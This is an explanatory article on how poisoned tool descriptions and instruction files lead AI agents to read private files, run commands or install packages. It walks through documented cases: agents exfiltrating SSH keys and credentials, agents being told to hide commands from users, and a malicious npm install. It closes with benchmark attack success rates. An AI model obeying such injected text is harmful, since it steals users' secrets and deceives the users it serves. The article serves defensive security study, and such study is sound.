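# Privilege escalation through injected tool instructions: system commands, protected files and the limits that contain them

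## How tool descriptions reach an agent, and whose access it uses

Privilege escalation through injected tool instructions is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like read a file, send an email or run a command on the computer. The model's main source of information about each tool is the tool description, in which the tool's supplier explains what the tool does and how to call it. Whoever writes the description can add other instructions, such as to open a private file or install a software package, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. These are called injected instructions, and putting them in a tool's description or in the other data that accompanies a tool is called tool poisoning.

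The attack does damage because an agent usually has far more access than any one task needs. The agent runs under a user's account on their computer and can open nearly everything they can.

For example, a documentation assistant might have three tools: read_file, write_file and run_command. A user asks it to summarise three files in a project folder (install.md, usage.md and faq.md) and save the summary there. The job needs four calls, three to read and one to write. If the assistant makes a fifth call, something has gone wrong, but explaining exactly what requires some background.

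### From the tool list to the result

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application, called the host, discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called servers. For each server, the host has a component called a client that manages the connection. Some servers run on remote machines, while others run on the user's computer, where the host often starts them itself.

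According to the standard's official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), the client sends the server a tools/list request, and the server answers with an entry for each tool. Older accounts start with a handshake between the two, which the July 2026 revision removed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The entry for read_file would hold the tool's name, perhaps a friendlier title for display, the description, and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts, in this case only the file's path. The schema can also include a short description of each argument, so the supplier has more than one place to put free text.

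The application does this for every known server and merges the responses into one registry. In the simplest design, it then copies the whole registry into the model's context, the text the model processes to produce its next output. All of this can happen before the user types anything.

The user now asks for the summary. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model decides whether to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description. The model outputs structured text containing a tool name and arguments, such as read_file and the path of install.md, but it does not open the file itself. The application intercepts the proposed call and sends the server a tools/call request. The server reads the file and returns its contents, which the application adds to the conversation. The model then runs again with the longer context, and the cycle repeats until it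 answers without proposing another call.

The model outputs a tool call, which ordinary software then executes. Most defences act between these two steps, because a program can inspect the call and refuse it before it runs.

Where a tool description appears in the context also matters, because model developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the Claude API builds a system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt, with the tool definitions placed before the developer's text. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) has developers define their functions in the developer message. When instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages.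 A function's description therefore sits in a message that outranks the user's, while the function's output ranks last.

Does the description inherit the rank of the message around it? OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, has a general rule that points that way. Instructions in the unquoted plain text of a system, developer or user message take on that message's authority, and tool outputs and text marked as untrusted have none unless a higher instruction grants it. Read literally, this means that a stranger's tool description, pasted as plain text into a developer message, would borrow the developer's authority. That is an inference from the general rule, and probably nobody at OpenAI wants the result. (OpenAI also cautions that its production models do not yet fully match the document.)

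The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification leaves a similar gap. Its *Tools* section requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional properties describing how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This requirement does not cover the tool's description, which is a separate field.

Tool descriptions exist to direct the model, so training models to ignore every instruction in them would also block legitimate ones. Anthropic advises developers to describe when the model should use a tool and how the tool behaves. In an example from the MCP specification, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which a second tool needs to add an item. The specification suggests stating in the first tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account. A description could also legitimately tell the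 model to call the first tool before the second, even though that instruction involves another tool. A malicious instruction can have the same form. The difference is whether the user's task calls for the action, which the model can't determine from the description alone.

### Influence without a call

The model reads all the loaded descriptions together, so one tool's description can change how the model uses another tool. Invariant Labs, an agent security company, called this shadowing in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and demonstrated it on a commercial coding agent.

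Suppose the user of the documentation assistant connects a second server, whose only tool converts dates. The tool's description contains a false statement about how the assistant should use read_file. The model never calls the new tool, because summarising three files involves no date conversion. But the false statement is in the context when the model composes its read_file calls, and it can alter them. The second server supplied the description in its response to the tools/list request and receives no tools/call request, so a log of the session would show calls to trusted tools only.

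This can happen even though MCP isolates servers from one another. Among the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The principle restricts what flows from the host out to the servers. Shadowing depends on what flows the other way, from the servers into the context that the host assembles. A server that learns nothing about its neighbours can still supply text that the model reads alongside theirs. (The attacker does have to guess which other tools are present, which is easy enough for something as common as a file reader.)

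Not every application loads every description. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* recommends progressive discovery for hosts with many tools. The host fetches the full list but gives the model only a search tool at first, and it loads a complete definition when the model looks for one. This is meant to save context space. In the example given, loading everything up front takes about 150,000 tokens (word fragments), against about 2,000 on demand. It should also reduce shadowing, because a description that never enters the context cannot influence the model. The protection would be partial at best, since the search returns tool names with brief descriptions, and a malicious supplier can write text that matches common searches. Under the same guidance, loading everything is fine while the definitions take up only a small part of the context, with a suggested threshold between 1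 and 5 per cent, so an assistant with three or four tools would normally load them all.

People who know about injected instructions have mostly met them in tool results, such as a web page or email containing text aimed at the model. Tool poisoning puts the text in the tool's description instead, which changes what a defender can do. An injection in a result reaches the model only if the agent calls the tool and happens on the bad content. An injection in a description reaches the model without any call, at the start of every conversation for which the application loads that tool. Fewer people can plant text in a description, but they are better placed to reach the model. The description comes from the tool's supplier or from someone who has taken control of the supplier's server, whereas anyone who can email the user can plant text in a result.

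Where text appears in an agent's context matters because the main training-based defence concerns tool results. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy gives tool output no authority by default. Anthropic has developers return results inside a user message, in a block labelled as a tool result, which at least marks where the content came from. A tool description has no such label, and only its place in the list of tools sets it apart from the developer's own words.

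### The account behind the call

A planted instruction to read a file works only if the operating system allows the read, under rules much older than language models.

Unix-like systems run every program under a user account and record which accounts may read, change or run each file. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks whether the program's account has permission. The administrator's account, named root, is not restricted by ordinary file permissions, so an attacker who gets into a machine as a normal user will usually try to become root next.

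A program that a user starts runs under that user's account, and so by default does any program that the first one starts. The documentation assistant therefore runs as its user, and so does the local server behind read_file. To open a file, the server names it and asks to read it. If the account has permission, the read succeeds. Nothing in the request records why the program wants the file, or who suggested the name. Access of this kind is ambient authority: a program holds it because of the account it runs under, and can use it simply by naming a file or a command. (A remote server relies on other credentials, often a login token, but the pattern is much the same. Whoever gets the agent to make the call gets the benefit of the token.)

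The standard example of how ambient authority fails dates from 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and the compiler had permission to write there so that it could store statistics on which language features people used. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user, who had no permission to write in SYSX, named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

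The compiler was the deputy, a program with legitimate access of its own that acts on someone else's behalf. It was confused because it used its own permission to write to a file that the user had named. Every check in the system worked as designed, but none tested whether the user was allowed to write to that file.

An agent with a poisoned tool description is in nearly the same position. The supplier of the description cannot open the user's files, but the agent can, and the supplier's text gives it a file name. The agent is arguably a worse deputy than the compiler, because the compiler took file names from one well-defined place, whereas a model can take them from anything in its context. Willison, a developer who writes often about injected instructions, argues that language models are extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks because they readily trust any text that sounds convincing.

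Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both refers to a file and grants permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the Tymshare user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user didn't have. The documentation assistant's user would hand over three files open for reading and one open for writing. A path in a tool description would then not give the assistant access to a file by itself. Mainstream operating systems don't run ordinary programs this way, so people who deploy agents have to get a similar effect by adding restrictions from outside.

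The principle behind those restrictions, least privilege, is older than Hardy's article. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, includes it in a list of design principles for secure systems. As quoted on the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, it says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Another principle on the list, complete mediation, requires a check of every access to every object. A normal Unix machine does fairly well on complete mediation, because the system checks each attempt to open a file, but it does badly on least privilege, because the check allows for everything the account may ever need, which is usually far more than the current job requires.

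### When an agent's action counts as escalation

In classic computer security, privilege escalation means getting past a boundary between accounts to gain access that the operating system should have blocked. It is vertical when an ordinary user exploits a bug to gain root privileges, and horizontal when one user accesses the files of another user at the same privilege level.

Suppose the fifth call in the running example reads /etc/passwd, the file in which a Unix machine lists its accounts. Every account can normally read that file, because ordinary programs use it to turn account numbers into names. Modern systems keep the passwords, in scrambled form, in a separate file, /etc/shadow, which ordinary accounts cannot read. In reading /etc/passwd, the assistant exploits no bug and gains no other account's access, so by the classic definition there has been no escalation.

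Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, proposed a definition that does catch it, and then built an access-control system around it. They measure an agent's actions against the user's request and leave the account's permissions out of it. In their notation, an action τ is a triple (a, t, args): agent a calls tool t with the arguments args. A message from one agent to another also counts as an action. For a request q, let T_q be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it produces an action τ such that

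τ ∉ T_q

that is, any action outside the minimal set. For the documentation assistant,

T_q = { read_file(install.md), read_file(usage.md), read_file(faq.md), write_file(summary.md, *text of the summary*) }

and the fifth call, read_file(/etc/passwd), is not a member. The operating system's verdict and the definition's verdict are answers to different questions, and they come apart in exactly the case that matters:

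| Call by the assistant | In T_q? | Does the account have access? |
|---|---|---|
| read_file on the three project files | yes | yes |
| write_file on the summary | yes | yes |
| read_file on /etc/passwd | no | yes |
| read_file on /etc/shadow | no | no |
| run_command, with any harmless command | no | yes |

Classic defences deal with the fourth row, but injected instructions mostly operate in the third and fifth. No call to run_command belongs to T_q, so the assistant has an entire tool that it doesn't need for this request. Unlike file permissions, the definition also depends on the request. If the user had asked for a list of the accounts on the machine, reading /etc/passwd would be in T_q and therefore proper.

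The arguments are part of the action. Ji and colleagues show why this matters with an attack on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any untrusted content. In their smart-home test, the owner asked the agent to take a family member's ID from a recent message and grant that person access to the front door. An attacker's text in the message swapped in a different ID, so the agent called the right tools in the right order but gave the wrong person access. Under a definition based only on tool names, nothing would have been wrong. For the documentation assistant, the equivalent is a write_file call to the right path that includes text that doesn't belong in a summary.

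Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source, so they don't consider poisoned descriptions. They study attacks through the user's own messages, tool results, databases that the agent searches, messages between agents, and untrusted agents. But the definition also covers tool descriptions, because it doesn't depend on where a bad instruction came from. In one similar case they describe, hidden instructions in a third-party search agent's system prompt led it to ask a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door, which the lock agent did. They use the term "confused deputy" only for this kind of case, where one agent misleads another. In the broader sense that goes back to Hardy, a single agent that follows a poisoned description is also a confused deputy.

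The definition is so strict that an agent that opens a fourth file out of thoroughness, with no attacker involved, has escalated its privileges. Ji and colleagues deal with this by also assuming that agents stay within bounds unless hostile input pushes them out. That's a reasonable way to limit a paper's scope, but real agents do go out of bounds without hostile input, so an out-of-bounds call in a log isn't necessarily an attack.

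A harder problem is that nobody knows T_q when the agent starts work. Ji and colleagues concede that the set is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance", meaning that the definition assumes an all-knowing judge who can list the necessary actions. This is partly because the right actions depend on what the agent finds. If usage.md consists largely of references to a fourth file, a good summary may need that file as well, and no one could have known that from the request. The text of the summary is an argument of the write_file call, and it can't exist until the assistant has read the files. There may also be several ways to do the job. One run_command call could print all three files at once, but it would give the assistant a far more powerful tool, so "minimal" should refer to access rather than the number of steps. If a program could work out the exact set of calls from the request,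 there would be little need for a model to choose them.

Someone can write down in advance a looser set that contains T_q, one that lets the assistant read anything in the project folder and write one new file there, but run no commands. This set excludes /etc/passwd, and nobody has to predict the summary to write it. It would still let the assistant read a file of database passwords that a developer had left in the project folder, and a poisoned description could include an instruction to read that file by name.

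## What each kind of request could reach on a real machine

The injected instructions that matter most for privilege escalation ask an agent to read a protected file, run a command or install a package. A protected file here means any file the task gives the agent no reason to open, whether or not the operating system would block it. All three normally run under the user's account, so a desktop assistant can reach far more than a chatbot on a web page, as Li and Gao (2025) point out in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. The harm depends on what that account can reach and whether the attacker can collect the result.

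### Reading a protected file

Unix-like systems attach an owner, a group and nine permission bits to every file. The bits form three sets of three, the first for the owner, the second for members of the group and the third for every other account. Each set has one bit for reading the file, one for writing to it and one for executing it as a program. A directory listing shows the bits as letters, with a dash for each missing permission, so rw-r--r-- means the owner can read and change the file while everyone else can only read it. People also write each set as a digit, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, so rw-r--r-- becomes 644.

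When a program tries to open a file, the system first compares the program's account with the file's owner. If they match, the owner's permission bits apply. If they don't, the system applies the group's bits if the account belongs to the file's group, and the bits for everyone else if not. Directories have the same nine bits with slightly different meanings. Read permission lets an account list the names inside, and execute permission lets it pass through to the files themselves. An account without execute permission on a directory therefore can't open the files inside, even if the files themselves are readable.

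With typical settings, three well-known files compare as follows. The SSH key belongs to the person running the agent.

| File | Typical bits and owner | Can the user's own account read it? | Can another ordinary account? | Can root? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /etc/passwd | rw-r--r--, root | yes | yes | yes |
| /etc/shadow | rw-r-----, root | no | no | yes |
| The user's private SSH key | rw-------, the user | yes | no | yes |

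The agent has the access shown in the third column, so the operating system blocks only its access to /etc/shadow. The SSH key has the strictest permission bits in the table, but they don't protect it from the agent, because they only keep out other accounts and the agent runs as the key's owner.

The key is often also the most valuable of the three. /etc/passwd also lists home directories and login programs, which can help an intruder who is already on the machine, but the file is of little use by itself because it doesn't contain the passwords. /etc/shadow stores passwords as hashes, which a program can check a guess against but can't simply reverse. An attacker with a copy still has to guess until something matches, and then needs a way to log in to that particular machine.

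SSH, the secure shell protocol, is the standard way to log in to remote machines, and many developers also use it to send code to hosting sites such as GitHub. The user keeps the private half of a pair of keys, and the remote machine stores the public half and admits anyone who can prove they have the private half. A copy of the private key works as well as the original, so a thief who copies it can log in to other machines as the user without cracking anything. Those machines may include an employer's servers.

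CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes how SANDWORM_MODE, a self-spreading program that circulated through JavaScript packages in early 2026, used SSH when its other ways of spreading failed. It logged in to GitHub as the victim, copied the victim's projects, added a malicious dependency and uploaded the altered versions. An attacker with SSH access from one developer's laptop could therefore reach everyone who installs that developer's software.

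Some keys are harder to steal or use. If a key is encrypted with a passphrase, the thief must guess the passphrase first. A key stored in a hardware device never exists as a readable file, and some servers accept connections only from a company's own network. But a developer's home directory usually holds other secrets with the same weakness, such as cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and database passwords left in project folders.

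When the documentation assistant reads the key, the key enters the model's context, but the attacker does not yet have it. The key must still be sent out in some way, such as in an email, a web request, an argument in a call to a server that the attacker runs, or even the summary itself if the user later publishes it.

Invariant Labs demonstrated a complete attack in April 2025, using the coding agent Cursor. The company built a malicious server with a tool that added two numbers but also took a free-text note, which addition doesn't need. The tool's description contained instructions to read two files, put their contents in the note, and talk to the user about arithmetic without mentioning the files. The files were Cursor's MCP configuration file, which typically holds the credentials for the user's other servers, and the user's private SSH key. The agent read both and sent their contents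 to the malicious server.

Li and Gao later reproduced the attack in four desktop applications and traced its steps. The model first calls the application's own file-reading tool. The application runs the call and returns the contents, and the model then calls the addition tool with those contents in the extra argument. This second call is an ordinary request to a server the user chose to connect, but it delivers the files to the attacker. Under Ji and colleagues' definition of escalation, both calls are out of bounds, the first because a sum requires no file and the second because of its arguments.

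Cursor asked the user to confirm the call to the addition tool, but the confirmation window showed only a simplified summary. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the entire SSH key, so the user seemed to be approving a simple addition. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, found a milder form of the same fault when they tested seven applications in November 2025. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to see the full values, so a stolen credential could be out of view.

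Invariant Labs gave no number of attempts, so its demonstration establishes that the attack can work and leaves open how often it does.

A malicious server that runs on the user's own computer can normally open the key without involving a model, because its code already runs under the user's account. The tool description gives the attacker something new mainly when the server is remote, because a remote server cannot open local files and has to use the agent's access. It also helps when someone has inspected the server's code but not its text. Li and Gao similarly argue that static analysis, the automated inspection of source code, doesn't cover tool descriptions because they are ordinary prose.

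### Running a command

The read_file tool takes a path and returns a file. The run_command tool passes a line of text to the shell, the program that interprets commands, and that line can do anything the account can do. It can read or delete any file the account has permission to read or delete, start other programs, contact other machines, schedule a job for next week, or combine several of these actions. The assistant's other two tools therefore add only convenience, and restricting read_file to the project folder doesn't limit what the assistant can read if run_command is left open.

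A command tool also lets an attacker send data out. Most systems include standard network programs, and most laptops allow outgoing connections by default, so a single command could read a file and send it to the attacker. In the Invariant Labs attack, the malicious server needed its own tool to receive the files, but with run_command the attacker needs only a machine on the internet that will accept them.

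The command runs as the user, not as root, unless something on the machine gives it root access. Many personal accounts can run individual commands as root through the sudo program, usually after the user types a password, and some people turn off the password prompt because it gets in the way. In that case, the command can also read /etc/shadow. But an attacker may not need root, because on a laptop with one user, nearly everything worth stealing already belongs to that user.

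*Jumping the line*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, demonstrated an attack on the permission bits themselves. The company wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reported on the user's workstation. The description falsely claimed that the operating system required a certain prefix on every command. The prefix was itself a command that reset the permissions on the user's home directory and everything in it so that every account on the machine could read and write there. The description also included an innocent explanation of the prefix and an instruction not to mention it to the user. Trail of Bits found that the applications and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the description when using other tools, but it published no success rate.

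This is shadowing applied to commands. The extra command is included in a legitimate one and reaches the shell through a tool the user trusts. In the running example, the attack would have no effect while the assistant keeps to its four calls, since none of them runs a command. It would take effect if the assistant used run_command to print the three files, or the next time the user asked for something that requires the shell.

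Looser permissions help a person or program already on the same machine under a different account, such as a colleague on a shared server or an intruder who has broken into a web server with few privileges. For that intruder, the agent would have removed the boundary between two accounts, which is classic horizontal escalation. Looser permissions don't send data to anyone, so on a laptop that only one person uses, the attacker would gain little without another foothold.

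The command Trail of Bits used sets permissions to 666, which lets every account read and write but none execute. A directory without execute permission blocks access to the files inside, even for its owner. On an ordinary Unix system, the command as written would therefore be more likely to lock users out of their home directories than to expose the contents. This hardly weakens the demonstration, which was meant to show that a model would add a harmful command alongside a legitimate one, but the actual damage would differ from what Trail of Bits described.

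### Installing a package

A package is a bundle of code that developers reuse in their own programs. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, downloads it from a public registry along with any other packages it depends on.

Installing a package can run code as well as copy files. An npm package can include scripts that the package manager runs during installation, and pip may run a package's own build code when it installs from source. This has legitimate uses, such as compiling a component to suit the machine. The code runs with the rights of the account that started the package manager, which are the user's if the agent ran the command normally and root's if it ran the command as root. Dependencies can run code with the same rights, so a harmless package can bring in a harmful one.

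For an attacker, a request to install a package has some advantages over the other two kinds. It looks ordinary, because coding agents install packages all the time and the request mentions no suspicious file. The model also has to comply only once. After the package's code starts, it runs as a normal program with the user's access and its own network connection, and nothing the model detects or refuses later will stop it. The attacker must first publish a malicious package to a registry, which is not hard, since most registries let anyone publish. The agent also needs a connection to the registry and a tool that can start the installer (run_command, in the example).

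Some package managers, including pnpm, block the install scripts of dependencies unless the user allows them. A malicious package can still run its code when a program later imports it, meaning that the program loads the package for use. According to CrowdStrike, SANDWORM_MODE's 19 malicious packages ran their hidden loader this way. On developers' workstations, the loader collected some credentials immediately, then waited 48 to 96 hours before unpacking the main part of the program. Investigators would have to connect the damage to an installation several days earlier, and CrowdStrike warns that the gap may be longer than a security product keeps its records.

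Connecting an MCP server often means installing a package. Many users start local servers with npx, a command that fetches a package from the npm registry and runs it. Li and Gao point out that a common setting makes npx fetch the newest version every time, so the supplier can change both the code and the description after the user has approved them.

Neither Invariant Labs nor Trail of Bits tried an install request in these demonstrations. The clearest real-world case of an agent acting on such a request involved a project file instead of a tool description.

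### Instructions in project files

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read an instruction file from the folder where they start. Developers use these files, often named AGENTS.md, to explain how a project works and what rules to follow.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a coding agent on a customer's machine that had tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package from a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years. The company's monitoring software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran. Its researchers found that the agent was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the end, presented the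 installation as tool setup.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suggests that a web page put it there, because a browser can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, under a name that the page chooses. The company built such a page and showed that the method works, but the customer's file may have arrived in some other way. The agent's part is better established, because Codex fetched and ran the malicious package when Forever Security ran the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine. According to VPNLab.io's account of the tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 per cent of attempts.

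This attack through an AGENTS.md file has a similar effect to tool poisoning, but the text need not come from a tool's supplier. An AGENTS.md file is meant to contain instructions, and the agent normally has good reason to follow them because the user or a colleague wrote them. Checking every tool description on the machine would not have revealed the attack. A limit on what the agent could install would have worked the same way whether the instruction came from a tool description or a file.

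Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agents did what their makers designed them to do. That seems a little hasty, because an application could treat a downloads folder differently from a project folder, or ask the user before following a new instruction file. Asking might not help much, though, with people who are used to working in Downloads, and Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent there.

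### Flaws in the connecting software

Some attacks on MCP users work without deceiving a model. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-6514. The mcp-remote program runs on the user's computer and lets applications that support only local servers connect to remote ones. When it connects, the remote server may ask the user to log in and supply the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser. Affected versions did not check this address properly before passing it on, so a malicious server could send one that the operating system would run as a command.

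A flaw in mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 let JFrog's researchers run any command on Windows. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had only limited control over the arguments. Version 0.1.16 fixes the flaw.

The attack happens during connection setup, before the model has read any tool descriptions. The commands run under the account that started mcp-remote, so they can reach the same things as run_command. JFrog calls this the first full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario" against an MCP client, but it is referring to its own test, which opened the Windows calculator. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment recorded in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). That assessment is dated 9 July 2025, the day the flaw became public, so it doesn't cover any later exploitation.

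In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026), the security company OX Security reported a broader problem. To start a local server, the host reads a command and its arguments from a configuration entry and runs whatever it finds there. OX Security found products in which an outsider's input could reach that entry. Its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms and listed flaws in ten named products. The 200,000 in the title is an upper estimate of vulnerable installations, not a count of victims.

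Anthropic declined to change the design, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers who build on MCP are responsible for checking their input. This position has some merit, since a setting that exists to start a program will run whatever program someone puts in it. OX Security replies that Anthropic could have protected every downstream product by making one change to its official software kits, such as adding a list of allowed commands. Such a list would probably help, although an attacker could bypass the one in Upsonic, a product in OX Security's own table.

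Some of the OX Security findings depend on deceiving a model. The company sorts its findings into four families. One is injected instructions in coding editors, which in Windsurf led to commands running on the user's machine without any action by the user. The other three are web interfaces that accept input without a login, products whose added protections failed, and malicious entries in public directories of MCP servers. Nine of the eleven directories the company tested accepted its harmless trial entry.

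These flaws are treated separately from tool poisoning here because they have different remedies. Updating mcp-remote fixes CVE-2025-6514 whichever model the user runs, and without the update the flaw would be exploitable even if the model resisted every injected instruction. No similar update can remove poisoned descriptions, because the model has to read tool descriptions to use the tools. Restricting what the account's programs can reach, for example with a sandbox, reduces the damage in both cases.

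### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have put injected instructions in tool descriptions at least once, but the published evidence stops short of a theft carried out that way. The case is SANDWORM_MODE. Once it was running on a developer's machine, the program created its own MCP server in a hidden directory and added it to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. According to SC Media, which reported research by the security company Socket, the server offered three tools named after routine coding chores. Their descriptions contained instructions to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, npm tokens and other secrets. (CrowdStrike places the instructions in the server's "system prompt", but SC Media's account is more specific.)

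CrowdStrike does not confirm any case in which an assistant obeyed and handed anything over. The attackers didn't need one, because their code was already running under the user's account when it installed the server, and it collected tokens and keys by itself. The rogue server may have been a second way to get the same secrets, or a way to hide, since a coding assistant that reads files attracts less attention than an unknown program doing so. Such concealment is realistic, because only two of the 14 SANDWORM_MODE behaviours that CrowdStrike investigated produced a signal clear enough to justify alerting customers, largely because legitimate developer tools do the same things. The case shows that attackers thought the technique worth building, but not that anyone has used a description alone to get into a machine.

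A search of public registries also turned up little. In mid-2025, Li and Gao collected tens of thousands of MCP servers from four registries and scanned the tool descriptions for suspicious wording. They found 18 servers, most of them proofs of concept, including one that its author had deliberately made vulnerable for teaching. Five had descriptions that included instructions for the model to use another tool, apparently with no bad intent. One of these, for listing emails, included an instruction to call a second tool that marks messages as handled.

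Eighteen is a small number, but the search could easily have missed more. It covered variations on a known phrase and labels meant to get the model's attention, so it would miss a false statement in plain language that used neither, like the one in the Trail of Bits demonstration. The count also leaves out private servers and any server whose supplier changed the description after the summer of 2025.

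## How often agents follow these instructions

A poisoned tool description does no harm unless the model acts on it, so the simplest defence would be a model that refuses to. Models from early 2025 almost never refused. Models released in 2026 are much better at ignoring instructions planted in emails and web pages, but almost none of the published figures for them cover tool descriptions.

### The first large measurement

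Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits had shown that tool poisoning can work, but not how often. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often it works with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that other people can run on new models. The benchmark uses 45 real MCP servers, which offered 353 tools in total. Each test case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 drafted the cases, and the researchers checked by hand that one of the server's genuine tools could carry out the malicious action.

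For each case, the researchers put the poisoned tool in the model's system prompt beside the server's genuine tools, as if the user had connected one trusted server and one malicious one. They then gave the model the request and recorded which tools it called and with what arguments. An attack succeeded only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the poisoned description asked. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of valid outputs, which excludes garbled responses.

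Across 20 model settings the average was 36.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8 per cent, followed by Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2 per cent. GPT-4o-mini reached 61.8 per cent. The rates also varied with the type of attack:

| Type of attack | What it would look like for the documentation assistant | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool offers, and the model misuses a genuine tool | The user asks for a date conversion, and the assistant reads a private file | 36.7% |
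| The user asks for something else, and the model adds a call to a genuine tool | The user asks for the summary, and the assistant reads a private file first | 26.7% |
| The model makes the right call with an altered argument | The assistant writes the summary to a location the attacker chose | 46.7% |

Altered arguments probably work best because the agent still makes the call the user wanted, with only a detail wrong. Defenders would therefore see nothing odd in a log that records tool names without arguments.

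Models very rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3 per cent of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the malicious text and carried on with the user's request. On that occasion, this protects the user as well as a refusal would, but nobody learns that one of the connected tools is malicious.

Wang and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to safety training that focuses on harmful content. A request to read a file with a file-reading tool contains nothing harmful in itself, and is wrong because the user didn't ask for it.

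In another 18.9 per cent of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because a call to an unfamiliar tool is easier to notice, although it would still send a request to the attacker's server. Some of these calls may have been legitimate. For example, if a user asks for the time, calling a connected clock tool is reasonable even if the tool is poisoned.

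Alibaba's Qwen3 models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can switch this off. Attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded 14 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 41.8 per cent of the time with it on. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to work out how to follow the injected instructions.

Putting a malicious instruction in a tool description is not enough to make it work. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants them in tool results, and moved them into descriptions. On the same Qwen3 model, the success rate fell to 0.1 per cent with reasoning and zero without. Their explanation is that a tool result is the newest thing in the context when the model reads it, whereas a description is one entry in a long list, and a bare command there has no connection to the user's request. The 36.5 per cent therefore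 depends a good deal on how Wang and colleagues wrote their descriptions, and is not the chance that any given malicious description succeeds.

### What the MCPTox score leaves out

MCPTox scores the calls a model proposes in a single turn. In a two-step theft like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, it could count the file read as a success before any data had left the machine. It could also underestimate how often attacks succeed, because a longer conversation gives the planted text more opportunities to take effect.

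The score also measures the model without the application around it, so no permission rule inspects the proposed call and no approval prompt appears. This is a reasonable way to isolate the model's contribution, but 36.5 per cent is therefore not a rate of successful attacks on users.

Testing the whole application did not produce better numbers at the time. *MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 types of attack on three platforms: Claude Desktop, OpenAI's and Cursor. Attacks from the server's side, the group that is closest to tool poisoning, succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time on all of them. Attacks on the host application succeeded 58.3 per cent of the time on Claude Desktop, 75 per cent on OpenAI's platform and 81.7 per cent on Cursor, largely through flaws in the software. (A later comparison of agent frameworks, which belongs with the checking of tool descriptions, also found that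 the application matters.)

The published MCPTox results don't give separate success rates for protected files, system commands and package installs. Wang and colleagues sort their cases into risk categories such as privacy leakage and message hijacking, but they break down the success rates only by type of attack, as in the table above. Nearly half of the cases alter an argument, such as the recipient of an email. For the documentation assistant, 26.7 per cent is a more relevant figure than the overall average because it covers cases where the user's request never calls for the poisoned tool, but it still mixes file reads with other actions.

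The text of the latest version gives the benchmark's size as 1,348 test cases, but the counts for the three types of attack (224, 548 and 725) add up to 1,497. This discrepancy makes the averages hard to reproduce exactly, but it is unlikely to change the conclusion that the models of the time were easy to mislead.

As another limitation, Wang and colleagues note that they didn't tune their attacks against any particular defence. An attacker who can test a description on the target model and revise it repeatedly should do better than a fixed set of test cases. Any tool supplier can do this privately before publishing the tool.

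### Wider benchmarks

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further by running both the genuine and the malicious tools. Its 2,000 attack instances are built from 65 tasks and 405 tools, and cover 12 types of attack across three stages of an agent's work (planning, calling a tool and handling the result). One type puts an injected instruction in a tool's description. Others give a malicious tool a name very similar to a trusted tool's, ask for an argument the tool doesn't need, or return a false error message that contains instructions.

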